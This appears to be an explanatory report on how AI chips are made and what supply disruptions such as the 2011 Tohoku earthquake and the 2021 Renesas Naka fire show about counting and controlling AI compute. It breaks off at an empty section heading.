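# What semiconductor supply disruptions show about counting and controlling AI compute

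## How an AI chip is made, and what counting and controlling compute mean

An AI chip is a processor used to train and run artificial-intelligence models, together with its attached memory. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Compute is the processing capacity these chips provide. Firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and elsewhere each contribute a part of the finished chip, and several have no ready replacement. Earthquakes, fires, wars, shortages and export bans have disrupted this supply chain many times, and each disruption tested whether chipmakers could do without particular plants or materials.

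People who want to govern AI are interested in the same plants. Some proposals require a reliable count of the world's AI chips, others would keep chips away from certain buyers, and both depend on so few firms making them. A factory whose loss would halt production is not necessarily a good place to count chips or refuse to supply them. Every chip starts on a silicon wafer, for example, but a wafer maker sells much the same disc for a phone processor as for an AI chip, so it can hardly count the AI chips from its own sales.

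### From silicon wafer to data center

Nvidia designs its Blackwell chips but owns no fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie in *How AI Chips Are Made*. The engineers work from a kit of specifications that the chosen fab supplies for one process generation (a generation of chipmaking technology, such as 5 nm or 3 nm). The design therefore fits that fab's process, and moving it to a rival's fab means repeating much of the work.

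The fab starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimeters across. Suppliers grow the silicon in furnaces, slice it and polish it. Wccftech, a technology news site, lists Shin-Etsu Handotai, SUMCO, GlobalWafers, Siltronic and SK siltron among the firms that supply most of the world's wafers, and considers wafer supply less risky than fabrication.

Lithography then prints the circuit. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist and exposes it to ultraviolet light in the pattern of a stencil called a photomask. Developing the photoresist opens gaps in it. The fab etches away the material under the gaps, strips off the remaining photoresist and starts on the next layer. Hundreds of steps, including rounds of polishing, cleaning and implanting impurities, build up first the transistors and then the metal wiring above them. The finest patterns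 need an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese firm that manufactures other companies' designs, has about 90 percent of the world's advanced fabrication. A finished wafer costs roughly $17,500 to $20,000 and holds dozens of usable logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating.

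A wafer usually spends three months or more inside the fab. In its modeling, Epoch AI assumes that the finished chip is sold about ten weeks after the wafer is completed: one to four weeks to test the wafer and cut it into dies, then around eight for packaging, final assembly and more tests. These assumptions have wide ranges. A separate Epoch AI estimate is that the logic die is made about 16 weeks before the chip ships, which suggests how roughly outsiders can date the steps.

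Meanwhile, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They stack several memory dies, connect them vertically through the silicon, and ship the stacks to the packaging plant, which cannot begin without them. Epoch AI assumes that the memory goes into the package about eight weeks before the chip is sold, though its range extends to sixteen weeks.

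Advanced packaging joins memory and logic. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), logic dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with far denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. A Blackwell chip combines two logic dies with eight HBM stacks, as the electronics trade publication I-Connect007 reports, and a packaging failure can ruin all of them. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's fab in Phoenix, which NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* presents as bringing AI manufacturing back to the United States. The fab removed the need to make the dies in Taiwan, but they still had to be shipped there for packaging, because all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan at the time.

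The substrate, a small multilayer board under the interposer, carries power and signals to the circuit board below. Japan's Ibiden is a leading supplier. Server makers such as Foxconn then mount the packaged chips on boards and the boards in racks, and data-center operators add switches, optical links, power and cooling. All of this adds time beyond the ten weeks. Taiwan is central to server manufacturing as well, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), but assembly also takes place in countries near the data centers, such as Mexico. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes this part of the chain, through which the chips reach their owners, as much harder to trace because of its many components.

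### Why chips became the thing to count or restrict

The standard case for governing AI through compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which compares compute with the other things AI developers need: data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can easily copy an algorithm once it is published, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can cut off everyone else's access, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory, but no one can measure talent this way. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, housed in buildings whose heavy electricity use and cooling are easy to notice.

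High costs further limit who can make AI chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* reports that chips are the most expensive item in an AI data center and that a leading fab costs tens of billions of dollars. A newcomer also needs know-how that is hard to copy. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four largest US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used $52 billion of chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion the year before.

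Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how few suppliers there are at each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging scores 8,100, and HBM scores 4,174, about the same as a market of 2.4 equal firms. Most of the public argument about monopoly concerns the use of leading AI models, which scores only about 1,150.

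Akimitsu adds that the danger at such a step is losing the input, because a higher price for it barely changes the cost of the product. This is true of a material like gallium, of which a chip needs very little. It is mostly true of the logic die, which Epoch AI puts at 13 to 14 percent of an AI chip's component cost, so a 50 percent price rise would add about 7 percent to the total. For memory, a price rise matters as well as a loss of supply, because HBM had reached about two-thirds of component cost by the end of 2025 and the same rise would add about a third to the total.

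The case for governing AI through compute has limits, and Sastry and colleagues list most of them. Better algorithms and faster hardware let a developer do more with fewer chips. Some narrow models could be dangerous even with little compute. Restrictions give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain. Close monitoring can expose trade secrets, and an authority that decides who gets compute holds a great deal of power. The argument therefore depends on dangerous uses needing many chips and on few firms making those chips, and these conditions may not last.

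### Counting is one task, controlling another

Compute accounting means keeping and checking a record of how many AI chips exist, where they are and who holds them. A control regime is a set of national or international rules that restrict who may make, obtain or use the chips. Sastry and colleagues similarly distinguish visibility from allocation and enforcement, and they classify an international chip registry as a visibility measure.

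Counting and controlling compute can each exist without the other. A registry could log every sale without forbidding any. A government could bar the sale of EUV machines to a rival country, which would limit the number of advanced chips made there, without knowing how many chips exist anywhere. In practice, a ban on selling the chips themselves needs some records to support it. Otherwise nobody will notice diversion, which is the movement of chips or parts to an owner or place that the rules or the records do not allow for.

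Public data on who owns AI chips and where they are remain limited. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate, based largely on company revenues, of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to an owning company, but it identified the buildings that house only 15 percent. It looked only for large facilities, so a determined search with legal powers would surely locate more chips. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and grouped the rest under smaller companies and unknown owners.

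Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter control regime, in which every chip sits in a monitored facility. It involves three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. As the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for undeclared chips is the first of these to fail. Satellites can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. This is why several proposals focus on manufacturing and would put inspectors or records in the factories.

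Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. However, they use the term "compute accounting" differently, to mean that a data center logs what its chips have been doing and shows that too few chip-hours are unexplained for a forbidden training run. This record of use requires a record of holdings first, because auditors can't check the hours of chips they haven't found.

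### What an interruption costs

A node is any stage, firm or plant in the supply chain. How much its loss costs depends on three lengths of time:

- Recovery time is the time the damaged node needs to return to its earlier output.
- Stock cover is the number of days that users can keep producing from inventory after supply stops.
- Substitution time is the time users need to qualify another supplier, material or design.

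The ideas come from work on car manufacturing. In *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) built a model for Ford around a "time to recover" for each supplier site and a "time to survive", the longest the whole system could run without loss after that site failed. Their time to survive combines inventory with alternative suppliers. Time to recover can likewise combine repair with replacement, since a second shift at another plant counts as recovery if it restores the volume, according to the trade publication SCDigest. For chips it is useful to separate the two, because the damaged plant's owner repairs it while customers have to requalify replacements, and the times these take can differ by many months.

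With the three times apart, the loss is simple to state:

**Output lost = daily output of the node × max(0, the shorter of recovery time and substitution time − stock cover)**

Suppose a fire stops a plant that packages 1,000 chips a day. Repairs will take 90 days, while the plant's customers would need 150 days to qualify another plant, and they hold 30 days of packaged chips. Repairing the plant is faster than switching, so the customers go without chips for 90 − 30 = 60 days and lose 60,000 chips.

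The formula tends to overstate the damage because real plants restart in stages and work overtime afterward. Simchi-Levi and colleagues point out that it can also understate the damage, because customers of a failed supplier may all turn to the same backup at once. Goods already moving through later steps delay a loss but don't reduce it. If a logic fab stopped tomorrow, finished chips would keep appearing for about ten weeks, because those wafers had already left the fab, and then the full shortfall would follow. Only stock beyond the normal flow can make up for lost production.

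Even this rough arithmetic can be useful in a crisis. In February 2020, Simchi-Levi and a colleague estimated when typical companies would run out of parts because of COVID-19, and predicted that plant shutdowns in the United States and Europe would peak in mid-March. Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) says that press reports from the week of March 16 confirmed the prediction. This is only one forecast, and the account comes from a university that now employs one of the forecasters, but the predicted date was specific and made public in advance.

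A single point of failure is a node whose loss stops the final product because nothing can replace it before stocks run out. A chokepoint is a node whose few holders can refuse to supply others and cannot soon be replaced. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, applied the word to the tools, materials and software that China needed for advanced chips and could then get only from the United States and its allies. A burned plant can be repaired on a schedule, but a government can refuse a license for as long as it likes, so substitution time is the only dependable limit on the loss from a refusal.

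Five questions make the disruptions comparable: what stopped, how long it stopped, what cushioned the loss, who could see the dependence beforehand, and what users did next. Who could see the dependence matters for compute accounting as much as for factory managers. Ford had up to ten tiers of suppliers between itself and its raw materials, and carmakers typically had good information only on their direct suppliers, which were reluctant to name their own suppliers. A regulator trying to follow chips through the supply chain would meet the same reluctance. What users did next matters because a customer that has since doubled its stocks or qualified a second source no longer has the weakness that the disruption exposed.

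The disasters on record are a biased sample. If the customers of the invented packaging plant held 100 days of stock, the same fire would not reduce their output, and hardly anyone outside the industry would hear of it. Ford's figures suggest how common that outcome may be. Of the 4,534 supplier sites in the model, 2,773 could be shut for their whole recovery time without reducing Ford's vehicle output, while 408 would do very great damage. Several of the worst exposures were to suppliers on which Ford spent little. If accidents struck these sites at random, about three in five would not affect output, so a history built from famous shortages makes supply chains look more fragile than they usually are. Such a history can also make them look safer than they are, because it omits any site that has never failed for long, even an irreplaceable one.

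## The Tohoku earthquake of 2011

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the northeast coast of Japan and the tsunami that followed killed more than 19,000 people. The failure of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and other power stations left the region short of electricity for months. Factories there made silicon wafers, a resin for chip packages, and microcontrollers, the small processors that run a car's engine, brakes and other systems. Analysts soon warned of worldwide shortages of wafers and resin, but the loss of microcontrollers did more lasting harm.

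### Wafers and resin

Shin-Etsu, the largest wafer maker, could make 800,000 wafers of the 300-millimeter size a month at its Shirakawa plant, which met about 22 percent of world wafer demand, according to Digitimes (2011). In *Japan earthquake suspends supply of raw material*, Jelinek (2011), an analyst at the research firm IHS iSuppli, put the plant's share at 20 percent and added 5 percent for MEMC's Utsunomiya plant, which had also stopped. Jelinek warned ten days after the earthquake that losing a quarter of the world's wafer supply could seriously reduce chip production.

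Solar Power Management's *MEMC resumes wafer production in Japan* (2011) reported that MEMC restarted within weeks and aimed for full output of 300-millimeter wafers by mid-May. Shin-Etsu's Shirakawa plant took longer, resuming partial production on April 20, and was due to return to its earlier output in late June or July, according to CHEManager's *Shin-Etsu Aims To Lift Output At Quake-Hit Plant By Late June* (2011). A market analyst quoted in The Register's *Tech titans say sayonara to Japan in quake wake* (2012) confirmed that both companies were back at full capacity by July and credited large inventories with preventing serious harm in the meantime.

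Chipmakers held two to three months of wafers when the earthquake struck, according to Digitimes. With a quarter of supply missing, these stocks would shrink a quarter as fast as they would with no supply, so if chipmakers shared them evenly they would last eight to twelve months, longer than the four-month recovery. The simple formula for lost output makes the stocks look too small because it assumes that the damaged plant is the only source. If both plants raised their output steadily from restart to full recovery, the total loss was about three weeks of world consumption.

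Companies did not actually share their stocks. Grace Semiconductor, a small chipmaker in Shanghai, bought two-thirds of its wafers from Japan, and an iSuppli analyst expected Shin-Etsu to serve its biggest customers first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disaster in Japan exposes supply chain flaw*. But wafer makers could move production. Evertiq (2011) reported that Shin-Etsu turned to its plants elsewhere in the world. SUMCO, whose Yonezawa plant was damaged, started backup production in western Japan, according to Semiconportal's *Quake damage recovery list*.

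Bismaleimide triazine (BT) resin, which goes into the substrate under a packaged chip, looked like a worse problem. Liu (2011), in *Smart-Phone Suppliers Facing Threat in Disruption of Supply Chain*, put Mitsubishi Gas Chemical's market share at 50 percent and Hitachi Chemical's at 40 percent, and neither had a plant outside Japan. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical suspended supply and refused new orders on March 14. One large Taiwanese substrate maker had a month of stock, and another had two weeks. People in the industry feared that Apple, Samsung and others might have to stop shipping phones if the suspension lasted more than a month.

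Mitsubishi Gas Chemical's factories had not collapsed, however, and the company planned to restore a quarter of its earlier output in April and all of it from the beginning of May. eeNews Europe's *BT resin in full production in May, says maker* put the gap at seven weeks and expected only a minor effect on chips. In April the company gave priority to materials for mobile devices, according to Evertiq's *MGC starts full production of BT materials in May*. Also in April, Lee (2011) reported in *Supply of BT resin for IC substrate products remains steady* that substrate makers expected their revenue to fall by only 10 percent from March.

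Some customers could also switch materials. Analysts quoted in Semiconductor Digest's *Japan quake hampering package substrate supplies* (2011) estimated that a BT shortage would expose 30 percent of Qualcomm's business, compared with 50 percent of Xilinx's. But Qualcomm already used epoxy-based laminates in some packages, and it planned to combine buffer stock with a change in its mix of materials, according to Evertiq's *Qualcomm sees no significant effect on supply chain*. The resin makers' recovery ran late. In May, neither had resumed full supply, and would-be competitors were working on their own versions, according to Lee's *IC material suppliers in Korea, Taiwan and China developing BT resins*. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical set up a second production site in Thailand in 2012, according to Bailey's *Mitsubishi Gas Chemical expands electronic materials plant in Thailand*. It still dominated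 the market enough in 2025 for its delayed shipments to worry chip packagers.

### The Naka microcontroller plant

Matsuo (2015), in *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism*, reports that Renesas made 44 percent of the world's automotive microcontrollers, and that its Naka plant alone made 20 percent. A car needed about 50 or more of these chips. The earthquake brought down walls and ceilings at Naka and damaged hundreds of precision machines. Matsuo had advised Renesas's predecessor companies and interviewed Renesas managers but no one at Toyota, so the paper has better information about the chipmaker than about its customers.

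Repairs went much faster than Renesas had expected. Carmakers, electronics companies and builders sent up to 2,500 people a day, who worked around the clock. According to Sasaki's *Disaster Management and JIT of Automobile Supply Chain*, the planned restart date moved from August 1 to July 15, then to June 15 and finally to June 1. Matsuo gives September 1 as the first estimate. Renesas resumed mass production on its two lines on June 1 and June 6 (Renesas 2011).

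This three-month figure, which people often remember, understates the recovery time. A microcontroller takes about two months to make, so Naka's first new chips were not due to ship until August. Renesas expected its shipping capacity to return to the earlier level only at the end of September, more than six months after the earthquake, and with help from other factories.

Switching to another plant was no quicker. In June, other Renesas factories and outside manufacturers supplied only 10 percent of Naka's earlier capacity. Matsuo gives several reasons:

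- Car companies accepted about one defective chip per million, against 200 per million in consumer electronics, and wanted chips to last 20 years.
- Customers certified each production line, so Renesas could not freely change its equipment or process. Its factories had also come from three different companies, each with its own methods.
- Parts makers wrote software for a particular microcontroller. A rival's chip might follow the same instructions but respond at a different speed, which would require delicate adjustments to keep the car safe.

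Naka made these chips with older, coarser technology than the building next door used for phone chips. These chips were hard to replace because customers had built so much around them, and a survey of the most advanced processes would have missed them.

Toyota's earlier experience had encouraged it to rely on quick repairs. In 1997 a fire stopped an Aisin Seiki plant that made 80 to 90 percent of several of Toyota's brake parts. Other suppliers took over the work, and normal operations resumed in six days. Toyota then decided to keep a single supplier for those parts, because a second one would cost too much. No one could learn to make a certified microcontroller in days, the way a machine shop could learn to make a brake part.

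Car production in Japan fell sharply. Matsuo's figures compare each month of 2011 with the same month a year earlier:

| Month | Toyota | Nissan | Honda | All carmakers in Japan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| March | −62.7% | −52.4% | −62.9% | −57.3% |
| April | −78.4% | −48.7% | −81.0% | −60.1% |
| May | −54.4% | +0.8% | −53.4% | −30.9% |
| June | −15.9% | +1.9% | −50.6% | −13.9% |
| July | −12.5% | +15.3% | −18.5% | −8.9% |
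| August | +11.9% | −2.5% | −17.2% | +1.8% |

Microcontrollers explain only part of this. Toyota initially listed 500 parts from 200 locations that would be hard to obtain, and 150 were still missing in April. Toyota was also close to normal output in July, before Naka was due to ship any new chips, so stocks, chips already in later production steps and other sources must have filled much of the gap. S&T Office Tokyo's *Toyota looks to develop ways to disaster-proof its supply chains* reports that Toyota cut 760,000 vehicles from its production plans through June but made up for much of the loss later in the year.

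Renesas had more trouble recovering its business. An analyst quoted by The Register said the company had to recommend competitors such as Freescale and STMicroelectronics to customers it could not supply, and doubted that all of those customers would return. Renesas's sales fell 10.5 percent in 2011, while worldwide chip revenue rose 1.3 percent. A strong yen also hurt Japanese exporters, and Renesas had been losing money before the earthquake. At the end of 2012, a state-backed fund and eight manufacturers, including Toyota and Nissan, agreed to invest 150 billion yen in the company. Renesas aimed to recover within a month from the next such earthquake and urged customers to hold 3.5 to 4.5 months' supply of chips. A fire stopped production at the same site again in 2021.

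Many of the forecasts made that spring overestimated how long repairs would take. An iSuppli analyst expected Shirakawa to need until October, and Toyota announced in April that its production would return to normal only in November or December. Forecasters had no good way to predict how many people would come to help, but they did have information about inventories, and those who used it made better forecasts. Digitimes had written in March that wafers would run short only if Shin-Etsu's stoppage lasted a long time. Jelinek expected inventories to last electronics makers through a two-week halt at companies that accounted for 70 percent of the world's circuit-board laminate.

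### How the losses spread

The earthquake gave economists a rare chance to measure how the effects of a local disaster spread through supply chains, because it struck without warning and directly hit only some firms. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit-reporting agency's records, which named the suppliers and customers of 750,237 Japanese firms. They identified 20,861 firms in the disaster area, then compared the sales growth of firms directly or indirectly linked to that area with that of firms further away in the supply network.

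Sales growth over the following year was 3.8 percentage points lower for firms with a supplier in the disaster area and 3.1 points lower for firms with a customer there. It was 2.8 points lower for customers of the first group and 2.1 points lower for suppliers of the second. Firms inside the disaster area grew 3.3 points less than other firms. These estimates use different control groups, but having a supplier in the disaster area seems to have been about as bad for sales as being there.

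Carvalho and colleagues also put these links into a model of the Japanese economy. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 percent of Japan's output, but they estimated that the disaster lowered national growth by 0.47 percentage points. If firms inside and outside the area had not traded with each other, the estimated drop would have been 0.21 points, so supply links account for more than half of the modeled damage.

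These are averages over every kind of business. The data show who traded with whom but not how much they bought, and annual sales don't show a stoppage that a firm makes up for later in the year. The 3.8 points are therefore of little use for estimating the effect on a factory that loses its supply of one irreplaceable chip.

In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015) studied US companies with Japanese parents. Inputs from Japan made up almost 22 percent of these affiliates' input costs, against 1 percent for other firms. The economists used monthly customs records to compare the affiliates' imports of parts and materials with those of other multinationals of similar size and industry. They had no monthly output figures for most firms, so they used exports to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in for output.

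Output fell almost exactly in step with imports. At the low point in May, the stand-in measure was 53 percent below its earlier trend. Direct production data for Japanese carmakers' North American plants showed a 59 percent fall in the same month, which suggests the stand-in was reasonable.

The study describes this rigidity with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. In its simplest version, a firm combines domestic inputs *F* with imported inputs *M* to produce output *x*:

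**x = [(1 − μ)^(1/ψ) × F^((ψ − 1)/ψ) + μ^(1/ψ) × M^((ψ − 1)/ψ)]^(ψ/(ψ − 1))**

Here μ is the weight of the imported input and ψ is the elasticity. As ψ approaches zero, production requires inputs in fixed proportions, and extra domestic inputs can't make up for missing imports. Suppose an input accounts for 22 percent of costs and half of it fails to arrive. Output falls by about 14 percent if the elasticity is one, a common assumption in economic models, and by half if it is near zero.

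In a more detailed version of the model, Boehm and colleagues estimated that the affiliates' elasticity of substitution was 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and 0.03 between materials as a whole and the firm's labor and equipment. Firms without Japanese parents could switch materials somewhat more easily, with elasticities of 0.42 to 0.62. The published version, *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2019), also found that firms' inputs strongly complement each other.

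These numbers cover only a few months, which is too short for most firms to qualify a new supplier. A longer study would probably find more substitution. The affiliates also bought mostly from their own parent groups, whose parts were presumably specialized. For both reasons, the estimates apply better to the loss of a microcontroller or AI chip component than to the loss of ordinary steel.

### Different suppliers, same factory

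Toyota had tried to avoid depending on one company for its electronic control systems, reducing the share it bought from Denso from 74 percent in 1992 to 43.6 percent in 2007. After the earthquake it discovered that all its direct suppliers of these systems bought the same microcontrollers from Renesas, and that Renesas made them at Naka. Honda used Denso, Keihin and Hitachi Automotive Systems, which all depended on the Naka plant too. Matsuo suggests that this may explain why Toyota and Honda took longer to recover than Nissan.

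According to Sasaki, carmakers imagined their suppliers as a pyramid, with more companies at each level down. By the 1990s the network had become more like a diamond, because specialized companies at the lower levels served many of the firms above them. Adding direct suppliers widened the middle of the diamond but left the bottom just as narrow. An AI company that splits its orders between two chip designers also gains little protection if both use the same TSMC packaging plants.

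Someone in the supply chain usually knew which suppliers it depended on. Matsuo finds it hard to believe that nobody at Toyota had noticed the dependence on Renesas, and considers it reasonable to assume that Denso had. But Toyota generally tracked suppliers only down to the second tier, and Renesas could be in the fourth or fifth. The company had no list it could consult in an emergency. It took a week to compile the list of 500 missing parts and three weeks to identify the damage to its supply chain.

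Toyota began building a supplier database in 2011. By that summer, the company could estimate the effect of a stoppage at any factory in Japan, according to Matsuo. When floods hit Thailand in October, the database did not cover suppliers there, and Toyota again faced possible shortages, this time of around 100 parts. A national register of AI chips would have a similar gap, because much of their production and use is abroad.

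Toyota then asked its roughly 200 primary suppliers for detailed information about their own sources, and recorded 1,500 factories and production items that it considered essential, its procurement chief told the Nikkei newspaper in an interview reported by Just Auto. Some suppliers were unwilling to disclose everything, according to SCDigest's *Toyota Taking Massive Effort to Reduce Its Supply Chain Risk in Japan* (2012). They had a commercial reason to withhold information even from a customer with Toyota's purchasing power, because a customer that knows where a supplier buys its parts can go there directly or press for a lower price.

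Toyota developed the database into a system called RESCUE with its direct suppliers in 2013. According to BloombergQuint, those suppliers enter the details of the smaller companies below them, so the quality of the data depends on what they know and choose to report. According to Just Auto, Toyota also wanted carmakers to share more standard parts, and asked for perhaps a few months' stock of specialized components that only one site could make. It aimed to cut recovery time from six months to two weeks.

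After a strong earthquake hit Niigata Prefecture in June 2019, Toyota confirmed within half a day that its suppliers had suffered no damage, The Japan Times (2019) reported. This was a fairly easy test because nothing needed repair or replacement. The database helps Toyota find problems quickly by recording which factories make a part, but a register of AI chips would also have to record how many parts each factory made and who received them.

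## The Renesas fire and the chip shortage of 2021

At 2:47 a.m. on March 19, 2021, a copper-plating machine caught fire in the N3 building at Naka, the Renesas site that the Tohoku earthquake had shut for three months in 2011. Firefighters put it out five and a half hours later. The fire hurt no one and left the building standing, but it burned about 600 square meters, or 5 percent, of the first-floor cleanroom, where the fab processes wafers. According to Renesas' *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire* (2021), too much current had flowed through the machine, whose casing and plating tank had little resistance to heat.

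Renesas first counted 11 burned machines, about 2 percent of those in the building, and then found 12 more that the fire had affected. The fire still stopped production in the whole building, because it had spread soot through the cleanroom and damaged the pure-water supply and the air conditioning. Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021) explained that the second floor was unharmed, but that the company could not make or ship anything from it alone because production ran across both floors. About two-thirds of the building's output went into cars.

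### Fifty-three days of lost production

Up to 1,600 people a day from equipment makers, materials suppliers, builders and other partner companies came to help, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021). They cleaned the floors, the walls and the space above the ceiling, and replaced the air filters. The cleanroom was working again on April 9, and production restarted on April 17 at just under 10 percent of pre-fire capacity. Production reached 88 percent at the end of May, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 9* (2021), and returned to 100 percent on June 24, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021).

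These dates allow a closer estimate of the loss than the simple formula gives. If output rose in a straight line between the reported figures, the building lost about 53 days of full production over 97 days:

| Period in 2021 | Days | Average share of output lost | Full days lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| March 19 to April 17 | 29 | 100% | 29 |
| April 17 to May 31 | 44 | 51% | 22 |
| May 31 to June 24 | 24 | 6% | 1 |
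| Total | 97 | | about 53 |

Renesas was aiming for 30 percent of capacity about a week after the restart and 50 percent by the end of April. If it met both targets, it lost about 49 days of output, or about 55 if it restarted from almost nothing. These estimates leave out the wafers that the fire ruined. Renesas reported in *UPDATE 4* (2021) that about three-quarters of its unfinished products were undamaged. If the chips took two months to make, as Naka's microcontrollers had in 2011, the ruined quarter amounted to roughly another two weeks of output.

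As in 2011, customers had to keep waiting after the factory restarted. Renesas met its target of restarting within a month, but it expected shipments, which mattered much more to carmakers, to reach their earlier level only around the third week of July, four months after the fire.

Renesas estimated that the stoppage would reduce its sales by 13 billion yen a month (about $118 million) and subtracted 2 billion yen for finished chips it still had, which suggests that it had less than five days of stock. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that its chief executive, Hidetoshi Shibata, expected supplies to carmakers to stop around the end of April and the carmakers to feel the effects for six to eight weeks. The larger stocks that Renesas had recommended after the earthquake would have covered the entire loss. *Renesas Fire Worse Than Anticipated, 3-Month Restart Prompts Production Cuts* (Oliver,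 2021) reported that Toyota and Nissan instead planned production cuts. Daiwa Institute of Research's *May 2021 Industrial Production* (2021) predicted that the fire would slow the recovery of Japanese car production until around July.

### Why the machines came quickly and other fabs could not help

On March 30, Renesas expected to obtain about half of the 23 machines in April and warned that some might not be available until after June. By April 19, it had secured 17 for April. It could do without another four for now because some of the new machines had a higher capacity than the old ones, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021). The last machine it needed, which polishes wafers, arrived on May 27.

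Japanese officials telephoned and emailed equipment makers in Japan and abroad on Renesas's behalf, although one admitted to Reuters, "We can't compel companies to act," as Kelly reported in *Japan calls for Renesas help from equipment makers at home and overseas*. The industry ministry asked the equipment makers to give Renesas's orders priority, according to the Taipei Times (2021), and Toyota sent workers. The effect of the calls is hard to judge because the equipment makers had their own reasons to help a large customer. If priority sped up Renesas's recovery, other chipmakers probably waited longer for their machines, and the same method would work poorly after a disaster that damaged several fabs at once.

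It might also have failed a year later. By 2022 equipment makers were themselves short of parts, and TSMC could not spend all the money it had set aside for machines, according to AnandTech's *TSMC and ASML*. The time a recovery takes in one year may therefore not predict how long a similar one would take the next year.

Moving production elsewhere was slower. About two-thirds of the products made in N3 could technically be made at Renesas's other plants or by contract manufacturers. *Fire at Renesas’s 12-Inch Wafer Fab Projected to Exacerbate Tight Supply*, by the market-research firm TrendForce, gave the same fraction for technology shared with other manufacturers, and singled out TSMC as able to help. But TrendForce thought it would be extremely difficult for any of them to find spare capacity. The main obstacles in 2011 had been certification and software, but in 2021 production lines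 were full even for products that could move.

SemiMedia reported that Renesas's own plant at Saijo, in western Japan, needed about 90 days from the fire before it could ship replacement chips. By then Naka was nearly back to full production. Renesas still expected to use the substitutes to make up lost sales by December, but they could do little for a carmaker that ran out of chips in May. Substitution time therefore has to include the wait for a free production line as well as the time needed to qualify it.

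### How the fabs filled up

The shortage had begun before the fire. According to TIME, carmakers cut their chip orders too early when the pandemic reduced car sales in 2020, and demand soon rebounded. Meanwhile, people were buying computers and game consoles, and firms that feared the US-China trade conflict were stockpiling chips. By February 2021, the average wait between order and delivery had reached 15 weeks, the longest on record.

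Fabs had little room to make more chips. They had run at less than 80 percent of capacity in early 2019, according to Knight's *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*, but from the second quarter of 2020 they ran at over 90 percent, which is close to the practical limit because the machines need regular maintenance. Chipmakers responded with record investment. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) cited an industry forecast of nearly $150 billion for 2021. The industry had never before spent more than $115 billion in a year. But new fabs take years to build, and much of the money went to the wrong kind of fab for this shortage.

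The scarcest chips came from older process generations. According to Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip* (2022), companies hesitated to build capacity for these chips because the technology was closer to obsolescence, and Intel, TSMC and Samsung put most of their new investment into advanced processors that were not in short supply. Even before 2020, chipmakers had struggled to get the machines that make the older chips. Demand for these chips kept growing. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that carmakers were increasing the silicon in their cars by 15 percent a year and that a smartphone needed two to three times as many power-management chips as it had five years earlier.

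A series of disruptions then removed some of the remaining capacity. In February 2021, winter storms in Texas cut off electricity and forced Samsung to shut its plant there, as Data Center Dynamics noted. That same month, an earthquake stopped the Naka plant for three days. In the summer, COVID-19 outbreaks closed semiconductor plants in Malaysia and Vietnam, and those that reopened ran at reduced capacity. In a year with less demand, inventories and spare production lines might have absorbed most of these stoppages.

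Carmakers suffered most visibly. They made nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected, and some analysts put the lost revenue at more than $210 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Raimondo Announces Results of Request for Information on Semiconductor Supply Chain*. TIME had reported a forecast of 3.9 million fewer cars than in 2020, which was already a bad year. Neither production figure separates the effect of the fire from that of the wider shortage.

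### Cheap chips in expensive machines

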